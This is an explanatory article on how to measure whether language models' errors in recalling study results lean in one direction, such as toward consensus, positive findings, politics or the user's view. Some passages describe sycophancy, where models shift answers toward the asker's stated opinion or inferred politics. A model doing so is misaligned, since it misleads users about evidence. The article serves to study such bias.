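# Directional errors in language models' recall of scientific results

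## What it means for an error to have a direction

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text, including many descriptions of scientific research. People ask them what studies found, such as how well a drug worked, whether a teaching method raised test scores, or how many jobs a policy eliminated. The answers are often wrong. The errors may scatter evenly around the real figure, or they may tend to fall on one side of it, for example closer to what most experts think or to the welcome conclusion that a treatment works. A count of wrong answers does not distinguish between these patterns.

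A hypothetical trial of a tutoring programme reports an effect size of d = 0.10. An effect size measures how large a difference a study found. Cohen's d, a common one, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread. On an IQ-style scale with a standard deviation of 15, a d of 0.10 is a gain of 1.5 points.

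Someone asks one version of a model for this figure ten times and gets 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.18. Every answer is wrong, but their average is 0.10, exactly the reported value. Another version gives ten answers between 0.29 and 0.41, with an average of 0.35, which turns a gain of 1.5 points into one of more than 5. The signed error is each answer minus the reported value. The first version's signed errors run from −0.08 to +0.08 and add up to zero. This is random error, which is equally likely to fall above or below the reported value. The second version's signed errors are all positive and average +0.25.

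A directional error is one that tends to fall on the same side of the true value, so it does not average out over many items. Ten answers about one trial do not establish this tendency, because the model may have mixed the trial up with a bigger one by the same team, or it may be wrong by as much in the other direction on another trial. Suppose the second version also answers 0.35 for a trial that reported 0.60. The two errors, +0.25 and −0.25, cancel, even though both answers have moved systematically toward a typical figure, which statisticians call shrinkage.

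### Reported, believed, true

In research, "true value" could mean the figure the study reported, the conclusion the field accepts, or the actual state of the world.

Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, describes about twenty years of research on a link between depression and 5-HTTLPR, a variable stretch of a gene involved in transporting the brain chemical serotonin. Researchers built theories about which parts of the brain it acted on and which other genes strengthened its effects. Then a meta-analysis pooled the results of 450 studies and found no evidence of the link.

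If a model is asked about one of the positive papers in that literature and answers that it found no association, the answer misreports the paper but is probably right about depression. A model that correctly reports the positive result has perfect recall, but may leave the reader believing something untrue. Graders would mark these two answers in opposite ways depending on whether they checked them against the paper or the meta-analysis.

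Recall has to be measured against the reported value, because the question was what the study found. The other two standards still help describe the direction of the errors. Consensus means the conclusion most experts in a field accept at a given time, as shown by surveys, systematic reviews or formal assessments. A model trained mostly on papers written before the meta-analysis could lean toward a consensus that no longer holds.

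### Which way the errors might lean

Errors of recall could drift toward the consensus or toward positive results, meaning that an effect exists or a treatment works. They could also favour one political side, the apparent beliefs of the person asking, or the position of an official or prestigious body, which may or may not match the consensus or the truth. Several of these directions often coincide. If a trial of a widely recommended vaccine reports 60% protection and a model answers 80%, the error moves toward the consensus, a positive result and the health authorities' position, so we cannot tell from this error alone which of them caused it.

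Cases where a lean toward positive results conflicts with a lean toward consensus are more useful. For example, if a study finds no link between a vaccine and autism, a lean toward positive results would lead a model to recall a link, while a lean toward consensus would lead it to recall the null result, or to omit a small remaining difference.

Official statements can also differ from research findings. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, report that during the COVID-19 pandemic the head of the US Food and Drug Administration said plasma therapy would have saved 35 out of 100 patients. The 35% was a relative risk reduction, the proportion by which a treatment cuts a risk. The absolute reduction, the share of all patients whom the treatment spares, was 3%. For example, cutting deaths from about 9 in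 100 to 6 in 100 reduces the risk by roughly a third but spares 3 people in 100. A model that answered "35 in 100" would err toward both the official statement and the more positive result.

A political lean is easy to mistake for a general tendency to exaggerate effects. Suppose a study finds that a higher minimum wage eliminated a few jobs, and a model recalls that it eliminated many. The error could reflect a lean toward opponents of minimum wages, or it could be ordinary exaggeration. Telling the two apart also requires testing the model on studies where a larger effect would favor supporters, such as one finding that the same policy reduced poverty.

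Errors that lean toward the user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy, have no fixed sign. If one person writes "I think that trial found a big benefit" and another writes "I think it found nothing", the model may overstate the benefit to the first and understate it to the second. The errors look random when the two conversations are pooled. A test whose questions never contain an opinion won't detect this pattern.

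### Recall and its neighbours

What a model can recall about a study depends first on pretraining, in which developers have the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numerical settings to improve the predictions. The finished model contains no table of study results. A figure that thousands of pages repeat tends to affect the settings strongly, while a figure that appears once, in a table near the end of a paper, may barely affect them, and the model can still produce a plausible number. Developers then usually train this base model to follow instructions and apply preference tuning, in which people or automated systems judge which of several answers is better and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. A judge who does not look up the tutoring trial can only go by how convincing the answer seems. A lean could therefore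 come from the pretraining text or from the judging.

In closed-book recall, a model answers from what it learned in training, with no document or search tool. An example is the question "What effect size did the tutoring trial report?" A wrong answer counts directly as a mistake about a remembered result only in this kind of task. Few experiments test closed-book recall, and most of the evidence comes from similar tasks.

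One task is to judge what the literature shows, such as whether a certain kind of tutoring works. A good answer takes every trial into account and may properly differ from the result of a particular one. Agreeing with the consensus is success on this task, so it cannot by itself count as a directional error. The answer does show which conclusion the model has available when it recalls a particular paper poorly.

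When a model summarises a paper it has been given, memory plays little or no part. If the summary still makes the effect sound larger or more general than the paper does, the error comes from how the model reads or writes. The same tendency may well affect its closed-book answers, but the summary is not evidence that the model has stored the wrong number.

In forecasting, by contrast, a researcher describes a trial whose results are unpublished and asks the model for the likely effect. The model has no result to remember, so its answer reflects its prior, which is what it would expect a study to find if it remembered nothing about that study. The prior is useful to know because a model that remembers a result incompletely will probably fill the gap with what it expects. This method requires that the results be absent from the training text, since otherwise the forecast is partly recall.

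### The human precedent

People also make errors that favour one direction, and psychologists documented this long before language models existed. Robert Rosenthal, who studied how researchers' expectations affect their results, counted the mistakes researchers had made in recording data in a few conveniently available experiments. The mistakes favoured the researchers' hypotheses more often than chance would predict, though the experiments were not a random sample and Rosenthal made no claims beyond them. His 1978 review of such counts found the same pattern. Critics, including Barber and Silver, argued that his early work overstated experimenter bias.

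Published statistics provide more evidence, because readers can check many of them using only the paper itself. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and psychologists conventionally call a value below .05 "significant". Readers can calculate it from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which papers usually print. In *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, Bakker and Wicherts (2011) recalculated the p-values in 281 articles. Around 18% of the results were wrong. In around 15% of the articles, at least one result changed from significant to not significant or the reverse, and the errors were often in line with what the researchers expected.

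Caperos and Pardo ran a similar check on Spanish journals in 2013. They found that, among the errors that changed a conclusion, more made a nonsignificant result significant than the reverse. In 23% of the cases evaluated, the error shifted Cohen's d by more than 0.10, which would be enough to double the effect in the tutoring trial or reduce it to zero.

*Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) reports the most lopsided count. Of 49 misreported results, 47 had a printed p-value smaller than the recalculated one. But the sample included only results that the papers presented as significant, and papers often print a range such as "p < .05". That range is still correct if the real value is .001, so the count could not include many errors that made a p-value too large.

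A much larger study, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015), found a milder lean. It used a program to recompute about 258,000 p-values from eight journals. Of the results reported as significant, 1.56% were nonsignificant when recalculated; of those reported as nonsignificant, 0.97% were significant. That is roughly 3,100 errors against 500, but most of the gap exists because the journals print nearly four times as many significant results as nonsignificant ones, so the rates are the fairer comparison. Even the difference in rates has possible innocent explanations. The program can't distinguish a misplaced decimal point in the test statistic from a wrong p-value, and journals may have been more willing to publish papers whose errors made results look significant. Nuijten and colleagues also did not know which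 results the researchers had hoped for.

In biology, something similar happens earlier, when researchers collect the data. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) found that studies tended to report larger effects when the experimenters knew which subjects had received the treatment.

All of these people had, or could have had, their own data in front of them. The survey by Morgan and colleagues is closer to questioning a chatbot. It gave 542 American clinicians short descriptions of patients and asked, for example, what they would tell one patient about the chance that warfarin, a blood thinner, would prevent him from having a stroke in the next year. Answering meant judging a body of evidence rather than recalling a particular study. An expert panel determined the correct answers from systematic reviews, risk calculators and major studies.

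| Treatment and outcome | Median estimate of benefit | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, stroke within 1 year | 50% | 0.2–1% | 39–50% |
| Blood pressure drugs, cardiovascular event within 5 years | 30% | 0–3.3% | 0–28% |
| Bisphosphonates, hip fracture within 5 years | 40% | 0.1–0.4% | 20–40% |
| Statins, cardiovascular event within 5 years | 20% | 0.3–2% | 19–33% |

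Measured against the absolute figures, which the question asked for, the errors are very large and all overestimate the benefit. They also conflict with the median clinician's estimate that Mr Miller's risk of stroke without treatment was 5%, since a drug cannot prevent more strokes than would have happened. Many respondents were probably thinking in relative terms, and three of the four medians fall within the correct relative range. Between 38% and 54% of clinicians, depending on the treatment, still gave answers above the top of that range, so some tendency to overestimate remains, but its size depends heavily on whether the answers are compared with absolute or relative figures. A model that answers "50%" when asked what warfarin does for a patient could be inflating the benefit, or could be giving a correct relative figure instead of an absolute one.

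Much of what researchers know about misquotation does not include the direction of the errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, a 2015 meta-analysis, estimated that about a quarter of references in medical journals misrepresent the work they cite to some degree, and that 11.9% do so seriously. These estimates do not separate errors that overstate a source's findings from errors that understate them.

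### What averaging can repair

Random errors cancel over many answers. If single answers typically miss by 0.05 and the misses are independent, the average of a hundred typically misses by about 0.005. But averaging does not reduce a bias of +0.25, however many answers are included. When someone fills a table of past results from a model's memory, for a literature review or a policy brief, adding more studies makes the average look more precise without reducing the bias.

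The rule about cancelling holds for averages of numbers, but it can fail for yes-or-no facts. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 patients, some on a new antibiotic and some on an older drug. The simulation set the new drug's true effect on the log odds of a side effect at 1.0. One of three simulated annotators, who labelled each record for whether the side effect had occurred, flipped 15% of the labels at random, and the estimated effect fell to 0.62. Random flipping moves both groups' rates toward 50%, which narrows the gap between them. For example, true rates of 20% and 40% become 29% and 43%. So if a model makes random errors about which trials succeeded, anyone who uses its answers to compare two kinds of treatment will tend to find too small a difference.

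The other two annotators were each right about 94% of the time but distorted the estimate more than the one whose errors were random, so choosing an annotator by accuracy would have given a worse estimate. One missed a quarter of the side effects among patients on the new drug and hardly any in the comparison group, which lowered the estimate to 0.37. The other missed 30% in the comparison group and few among patients on the new drug, which raised it to 1.43.

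Yang and Wang also tested real models on real data, from a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils. Human graders' scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. Eight language models rescored the same essays and produced effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated most closely with the human ones (0.73) still gave a rather modest effect, and the largest effect came from a model with a correlation of 0.65. Marking essays is a different task from recalling studies, and the human graders may have been biased too. Still, all eight models gave effects below the human figure, so averaging them would not have recovered it.

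## How the direction of errors is measured

To measure direction, a tester subtracts each study's published figure from the figure the model recalled and keeps the sign. Many tests discard the sign. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes a recall test in which Claude Opus 4.7 reported remembering 14 of 180 papers. None of the effect sizes it recalled fell within 0.20 of the published value. That score would be the same whether all the recalled figures were too high or half were too high and half too low.

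### Errors in recalled numbers

The simplest measure is the mean signed error:

mean signed error = sum of (recalled − reported) / number of studies

Before averaging errors, the tester has to decide which direction counts as positive. To measure whether a model leans toward positive results, the tester counts both a higher test score and a lower death rate as "more positive", and so flips the sign for deaths. The questions put to the model also have to allow errors in both directions. If a model is asked only for the size of an effect, not its direction, it can misremember a result of exactly zero only as something larger.

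One extreme answer can dominate the mean signed error. If a model recalls 5.0 for a study that reported 0.50, that error of +4.5 outweighs forty errors of −0.10. The median signed error is a useful check because a single extreme answer barely changes it.

Signed errors are hard to compare across studies whose effects differ greatly in size. Percentages look like a solution, but they treat the two directions differently. Recalling 0.10 as 0.20 is an error of +100%, while recalling it as 0.05 is an error of −50%, although both are wrong by a factor of two. An underestimate that stays above zero can never miss by more than 100%, and an overestimate has no limit. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, showed that people who choose between forecasting methods by their average percentage error systematically end up with methods that predict too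 low. The alternative Tofallis studied is the logarithm of the ratio:

log ratio = ln(recalled / reported)

With the log ratio, doubling a figure gives +0.69 and halving it gives −0.69, so the two cancel. An average log ratio of +0.18 means that the recalled figures are typically about 20% too high. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, written for models of Earth's radiation belts, recommends the median log ratio as a measure of bias.

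The log ratio and the signed error can lead to different conclusions. If a model recalls 0.10 as 0.20 and 0.80 as 0.40, the average log ratio is zero but the mean signed error is −0.15, because doubling 0.10 adds only 0.10 while halving 0.80 subtracts 0.40. The log ratio is the better measure of whether the model inflates results proportionally, but someone who plans to average the recalled effects is better served by the signed error.

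The log ratio is also undefined when the reported effect is zero or the model gets its sign wrong. Excluding those studies removes the null results, where a lean toward positive findings would be easiest to see. Signed errors can still be calculated for these studies. Odds ratios and risk ratios avoid the problem because "no effect" is 1 on those scales, and 1 has a logarithm.

A cruder measure ignores the size of the errors and counts how many fall toward a specified conclusion. The sign test gives the probability of a count at least as lopsided as the one observed if each error were equally likely to fall on either side. Five errors are too few to reach the conventional .05 threshold, because even when all five fall on the same side, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about .063. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) got this result when it tested a way to reduce anchoring, the influence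 of a number in a question on the answer. The method helped on all five items, though the task involved judgement rather than recall of studies. With 100 wrong answers, at least 61 have to fall on one side to pass the threshold. If a model's errors have a 55% chance of falling on one side, a tester needs nearly 800 wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

The 800 should be different studies, because asking about the same few repeatedly adds little information. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, had language models suggest likely values for the effects in a statistical model, which is a judgement task. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question and models from different companies. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one, because under the standard formula for correlated observations, 20 answers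 with a correlation of 0.92 are equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.92), or about 1.1 independent answers. Agreement among several companies' models therefore also adds less evidence than it seems to.

Much of the shared error that Zou and Liu found came from models giving each variable's effect by itself when asked for its effect with the other variables held fixed. Similarly, confusion between relative and absolute risk explained much of the clinicians' apparent optimism about treatments. A tester who finds a large, consistent error in one direction should check that the model and the answer key refer to the same quantity before looking for another cause.

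### When the lean is only shrinkage

When a model fills the gaps in its memory from its prior, a simple formula describes the result:

recalled = w × remembered + (1 − w) × prior

Here w is the weight on memory, from 0 (nothing remembered) to 1 (perfect memory). Suppose a model's prior for tutoring trials is an effect of 0.40, its memory of each trial is right on average, and w is 0.6. For a trial that reported 0.10, the model's average estimate is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.22. For one that reported 0.90, it is 0.70.

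| Reported | Recalled | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | +0.12 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The model recalls the trial in which tutored pupils did slightly worse as a small success, and it would recall a reported effect of exactly zero as 0.16. The mean signed error over these five trials is still zero, so a tester who checked only the mean would miss these shifts. Likewise, the average error over a whole literature can be zero even if the model shifts every surprising null result toward the expected answer.

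The formula comes from research on human memory. Xu, Hemmer and Zhang (2024), in *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory*, describe an influential model by Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues, who found that when people recalled the width of a fish in a picture, their answers drifted toward the centre of the range. In that model, the weight on the prior is the variance of the memory noise divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the true values. A weight of 0.4 therefore means that the noise has two-thirds as much variance as the true values. This weighting minimises the average squared error, so shrinkage makes recall more accurate overall but less accurate for unusual cases.

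Language models' estimates can also shift toward the middle of a range, as human estimates do. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models lines, paths and conversation transcripts and asked them to estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations. In one task, Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of the ratio between two line lengths shifted in this way. The models had the material in front of them, so this is evidence about how they handle uncertain quantities, but not about how they recall published results.

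A tester can detect shrinkage by fitting a straight line to the answers, recalled = a + b × reported. A slope b below 1 means the answers are bunched more tightly than the reported results. In the tutoring example, b is 0.6 and the intercept a is 0.16. The fitted line gives the correct answer when the reported result is a / (1 − b), which here is 0.40, the prior.

An overall upward shift in a model's answers does not by itself show that something more than shrinkage is going on, because shrinkage toward a higher prior can produce the same numbers. Suppose the same model also adds 0.10 to every answer. It then recalls 0.10 as 0.32, 0.90 as 0.80, and the expected result of 0.40 as 0.50. Plain shrinkage toward a prior of 0.65 produces exactly the same answers. To tell the two explanations apart, the tester has to measure the prior separately, for example by describing invented trials of the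 same kind and asking the model for forecasts. Shrinkage alone explains the answers if the forecasts average 0.65, but not if they average 0.40.

Another sign of directional error would be that the model moves some results further toward its prior than others. Trials that reported 0.10 and 0.70 are both 0.30 away from a prior of 0.40, so shrinkage with the same weight on memory should move each by the same amount, for example to 0.22 and 0.58. If the model instead recalls 0.28 and 0.64, it has moved the weaker result three times as far as the stronger one. This could mean that the model leans toward success, or that it remembers the stronger trial better, since a weight on memory of 0.4 for the weaker trial and 0.8 for the stronger one would produce the same two answers.

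The results being compared must also be equally surprising. Xu and colleagues discuss experiments in which people's memory of typical members of a category was more distorted than their memory of odd ones. Someone who sees several birds on a walk is likely to remember the cardinal as closer to the robin and the sparrow than it was, but to remember fairly accurately where the penguin was. If models behave similarly, they could recall a shocking result more accurately than a mildly unexpected one. Comparing a shocking result on one side with a mild one on the other would then make errors falsely appear to favor one direction.

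Another check is to vary how well the model knows the studies by comparing famous ones with obscure ones. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with images, blurring some of them to see whether the models then relied more on the prior, as they should if they were weighing uncertain evidence. Shrinkage should fade as memory improves, so if errors lean just as strongly in one direction for the best-known papers in a field, they need another explanation.

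### Errors about which side is right

Many questions about research have a category as their answer, such as whether a policy raised employment, lowered it or made no difference. The tester names two sides, A and B, and sorts the items by which side the reported result supports. The accuracy gap is then:

accuracy gap = accuracy on items where A is true − accuracy on items where B is true

A positive gap means that the model is more reliable when the facts favour side A. It says nothing about where the wrong answers go, and for this Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, introduced a directional error score:

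B = 100 × (errors toward side A − errors toward side B) / all errors

The score B (unrelated to side B) runs from −100 to +100. If a model makes 200 errors, and 90 match side A's expectation, 60 match side B's and 50 match neither (for example, "mixed effects" when both sides expected a clear effect), B is +15.

The two measures respond differently to an uneven set of items. For example, a test might have 878 items, of which 507 (about 58%) are true on side A and 371 are true on side B. Suppose a model recalls half of the answers on each side and guesses the rest, choosing A 58% of the time to match A's share of the items. On items where A is true, it gets 50% right from recall and about another 29% from guessing. On items where B is true, it gets 50% from recall and about 21% from guessing. The accuracy gap is 7.7 points.

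This model favors A only because it has learned that A is the more common answer. It wrongly answers B on 507 × 0.5 × 0.423 items and wrongly answers A on 371 × 0.5 × 0.577 items. Both come to about 107, so the directional error score is zero.

It would be tempting to conclude that the score is simply the better measure, but zero is the neutral value only for this particular way of guessing. A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest differently gets very different results on the same items:

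| How the model guesses | Correct when A is true | Correct when B is true | Accuracy gap | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 75% | 75% | 0 | −15.5 |
| In proportion to the shares | 79% | 71% | +7.7 | 0 |
| Always A | 100% | 50% | +50 | +100 |

A model that answers by coin toss has no lean but still scores −15.5, because A is the correct answer to more items and the model therefore gets more of those wrong. A model that always guesses A appears to have an extreme lean, but anyone who knew only that A is right more often would also get the most answers right by always guessing A.

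An accuracy gap of several points on an uneven test is therefore weak evidence that a model's errors lean one way, especially if B is near zero. If the gap and B are both clearly positive, the errors do lean toward A, but the model may only be overusing a correct impression of how results usually turn out. Using equal numbers of items on each side balances the test but doesn't change what the model has learned. On a balanced test, a model that guesses A 58% of the time because published results split that way would have the same gap of 7.7 points and a B of +15.5, so its errors would be directional even though the frequency of published results alone could explain them.

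### How a test can create or hide a lean

Someone has to decide which side each result favours, and the decision is often debatable. Random mislabelling makes a lean look smaller than it is. If there are equal numbers of items on each side and the labeller gets 20% of them backwards, a true accuracy gap of 10 points is measured as 6. Labellers who know the results can distort the measurement more, because it is easy to decide after the fact that a result was what one side had expected. Language models are convenient labellers, but they may share the lean that the test is meant to detect. It is safer to have people who disagree with each other assign the sides before anyone has seen the results or the model's answers.

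The items on one side may also be harder. Testers can match items by difficulty, but they need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the lean. If every current model leans toward A, most models will fail items where B is true, so those items will look difficult. Matching on other models' error rates would then remove some of the lean the tester wanted to find.

A study's fame matters at least as much for recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Model size and the amount of training text on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families. The study tested whether models remember which papers exist, and remembering what those papers found is presumably harder. If studies that favour side A have attracted more attention, models will remember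 them better and shrink their results less, and the accuracy gap will favour A even though the model treats both sides identically.

A tester can't control for a paper's fame by asking the model to identify it. *EconCausal* (2025), a set of questions about economic findings, tested whether 19 models could identify the papers behind 68 of the questions. Closed-source models gave the title, an author and the journal correctly in 22.7% of cases and open-source models in 0.6%, but identifying the paper had no consistent relationship with answering the economic question correctly. The researchers note that a model may have learned a paper's findings even if it can't name the paper.

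The wording of a question can influence the direction of a model's answer. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials with questions such as "How effective is X for Y?" or "How ineffective is X for Y?" When a model answered the positive version twice, the two answers agreed about the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time. When it answered one positive and one negative version, agreement fell to 72.0%. The drop was larger, from 78.4% to 70.7%, in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view over several turns. The models were given the evidence, so the study tested reading rather than recall. Wording might well sway models more when they rely on memory alone, but the study did not test that.

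A number in a question, as in "Was the effect larger than 0.5?", can act as an anchor and pull the model's answer toward it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when they were accurate. A model that recalls a trial only weakly is probably susceptible too.

A question may not be neutral even if it contains no opinion. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) studied six models' answers to political questions. Telling the models that a conservative Republican was asking moved their answers to the right by 0.060 to 0.092 on the study's scale, while a progressive asker moved them to the left by only 0.003 to 0.017. This difference would make sense if the models already assume that the person testing them is on the left. Recall tests would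 benefit from varying the apparent asker in both directions and reporting all the results, instead of treating the plain question as a baseline.

Refusals complicate the measurement because models do not refuse at random. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) generated answers to prompts about people of different nationalities and looked at what happens when an audit of biased language discards refusals. Of the three small models they used, only Llama 3.1 refused any prompts. In one set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In another set the ratio was 1.76, but it dropped to 1.15 when a version of the refusal filter failed to recognise curly apostrophes and missed 20 refusals.

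This could distort a recall test. Suppose there are 60 studies on each side. The model answers all 60 on side A and gets 45 right, but on side B it answers only 40, gets 30 right, and refuses the other 20. Accuracy among the answers is 75% on both sides, so the gap (A minus B) is zero. If the refusals count as wrong, the gap is +25 points. If the model would have got all of them right, the gap is about −8. Researchers should report that whole range, along with the refusal rate for each side, which Kashif and colleagues recommend that audits report.

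Refusals are a bigger problem when comparing models. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias about international conflicts, notes that once refusals are excluded, each model is scored on a different set of questions, so the scores are no longer comparable. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which tested political neutrality in several languages, tried two remedies. The first dropped an item only for the model that refused it, and the second dropped a topic in a given language for all 11 models if any of them had refused it. The second rule keeps the comparison fair but discards the most sensitive topics, where a political lean may be strongest. Adding context to the questions can reduce refusals. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Gemini declined 98% of brief questions in German about Swiss popular votes, but 13% when the question came with full context.

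Search tools should be off, because a chatbot with web access may look up the paper, and the tester then learns little about its memory. A correct answer shows that the chatbot can find and read sources, and a wrong one may come from a press release that exaggerated the result.

The people who check the answers may look harder at some errors than at others. Psychology papers contain more false claims of significance than of nonsignificance, and Nuijten and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that researchers don't double-check results that came out as they had hoped. The effect on a directional score can be large. Suppose a model makes 100 errors toward each side, and a grader who dislikes side A catches 90 of the errors toward A but only 60 of those toward B. The directional score would then be +20 toward A, even though the model's errors were balanced.

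Graders are less likely to catch errors toward one side more often than the other if they don't know which side an answer favours. A tester can also measure this bias directly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in manuscripts to see whether models acting as reviewers would catch them. Some errors reversed a trend, and others changed a claim that a method "performs comparably" into a claim that it beats all earlier methods. In a recall test, the tester could plant equal numbers of errors toward each side among the answers and check whether the graders catch both kinds equally often.

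### Why overall accuracy does not settle it

An accurate model's few errors still matter if they fall mostly in one group. This happened in Yang and Wang's antibiotic simulation, where the two more accurate annotators caused the most damage.

The simulation's settings imply that about 30% of patients on the old drug and 50% on the new one had the side effect, a difference of 20 points. Random mistakes in 15% of the labels shrank the difference to 14 points. The accurate annotator who missed cases mainly on the new drug shrank it to 8.

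The estimate is unbiased only if the errors average zero within every group the analysis compares. Overall accuracy can't show whether they do. A model that recalls 94% of trial outcomes correctly could still be a poor source for comparing drugs with talking therapies if nearly all of its mistakes are failed drug trials recalled as successes.

Yang and Wang also found a case where real models' errors changed the conclusion. An earlier study had found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more than it blamed them for bad news. When eight language models relabelled the study's news reports, two of them produced the opposite finding. Labelling news is a very different task from recalling papers, and the human labels may also contain errors, but the requirement that errors balance within each group is the same.

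### A design that could separate the explanations

A convincing test would use pairs of real studies on the same kind of question, with one result below the model's forecast and one above it, both equally surprising. For example, if the model's forecast for tutoring trials is 0.40, a pair could be trials that reported 0.10 and 0.70. The two papers would also have similar citation counts, publication dates and press coverage, so that the model had roughly the same chance to learn both. The tester would turn search off, ask for each result in several neutral wordings, and average the answers for each study so that it counts once.

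The sum of the two signed errors in a pair measures their overall direction. Shrinkage raises the low result by as much as it lowers the high one, so the sum is zero if the model recalls both studies equally well or equally badly. In the example of unequal pull above, where the model recalled 0.28 and 0.64, the sum is +0.12. With 100 pairs, a sign test would need at least 61 sums in the same direction for a significant result.

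A larger effect should also support side A in half of the pairs and side B in the other half. A model that exaggerates effects regardless of side will then have positive sums in both halves, while one whose errors favour side A will have positive sums in the first half and negative sums in the second.

This design depends on a good estimate of the prior. If the model's prior is 0.45 but the tester estimates it as 0.40, then with a weight of 0.6 on memory, shrinkage alone will give every pair a sum of +0.04. That mistake could fully explain a measured sum of +0.03, but not one of +0.12. Citation counts are also an imperfect guide to what a model has read, and few developers publish their training text.

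An experiment with a small model could remove both uncertainties. Researchers would invent a few thousand trials with made-up names and results spread evenly around 0.40, describe each one in the same number of passages, and train a model on the text. They would then know every result and exactly how often it appeared in the training text. Ma and colleagues similarly chose artificial tasks because no one can quantify the noise in natural material.

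Researchers could then change one thing at a time. One version of the model might see three times as many passages about the successful trials. Another might see balanced text and then go through preference tuning with judges who like encouraging answers. If only the second version recalls failed trials as successes more often than shrinkage predicts, the judging is responsible. Smith and colleagues found that recall depends strongly on a model's size, so any lean in a small model might be larger or smaller in a large one. The invented trials could show which causes can produce a lean, but researchers would still need the pairs of real studies to find out whether the models people use have one.

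## Tests of recalled figures and trial outcomes

Researchers have asked models to state effect sizes, trial outcomes and economic statistics from memory. None of these tests compared matched pairs of studies, and most counted only correct answers. Two papers on economic and financial statistics give signed errors. The published percentages allow a rough calculation of the direction of error for clinical trials, but not for effect sizes.

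### Effect sizes and other study results

The recall test in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* comes closest to testing whether a model remembers what a study found. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reference for each of 180 papers in psychology, economics and political science, along with one claim from the paper. They asked whether it knew the paper and, if it did, to give the direction of the effect, the main test statistic and the sample size. This was a side check on the main experiment, in which Claude reanalysed the original data and came within 0.05 of the published effect in 24% of the studies for which it produced an estimate.

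The paper does not report signed errors for the 14 papers that Claude said it knew, or state how many of those answers included a usable number. Readers may be able to calculate the errors from the files in the researchers' public repository. Even with all 14 errors, they could detect only a very strong tendency to err in one direction, because at least 12 would have to fall on the same side to pass the conventional .05 threshold.

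Some of those errors might also come from misremembering the sample size rather than the effect. Claude recalled test statistics, and the researchers converted them to Cohen's d using the sample size. Suppose a study compared two groups with 100 people in total and reported a t statistic of 2.5, which converts to a d of about 0.51. If a model recalled the t statistic correctly but remembered 50 people, the converted d would be 0.72, an error of more than 0.20. If it remembered 200 people, d would be 0.36. A tendency to remember samples as smaller than they were would therefore look like a tendency to exaggerate effects.

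The test is also a weak measure of whether Claude remembers the direction of a result, because each claim in the prompt already stated a direction that Claude could repeat. The researchers told Claude not to guess and let it answer "unknown", so any errors come only from papers it reported knowing.

In contrast, models made few errors in a test on famous medical trials. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name three key trials supporting a class of immune drugs for advanced lung cancer and to summarise what each had found. The models had no search tool. Evaluators checked the numbers and the statements about outcomes against the original publications. All 24 checked facts from ChatGPT were right, as were all 30 from Gemini and 51 of the 53 from DeepSeek.

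The models chose the trials themselves and often chose the same ones. ChatGPT and Gemini each named the KEYNOTE-024 trial in all five of their runs. Models probably remember such trials much better than a typical psychology paper, because so many other texts describe them. Qi and Pan also rated the models' choice of trials, their references and how current their guidelines were, but did not measure the direction of errors. They asked only for trials that supported the treatment, so their test could not show whether models remember failed trials as successes.

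### Which cancer trials stopped early

Public registries record whether a trial ran to completion, which is a simpler fact to remember than an effect size. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, tested four models on 675 phase 3 (late-stage) cancer trials that started after 2015 and had posted results. Fezzi showed the models each trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked whether they recognised the trial and remembered how it ended.

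The models answered that they recognised 89% to 99% of the trials, which is weak evidence that they did. They also gave the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, which is better evidence because nobody can work out an eight-digit identifier from a trial's design. When they gave a definite outcome, it matched the registry in 72% to 87% of cases.

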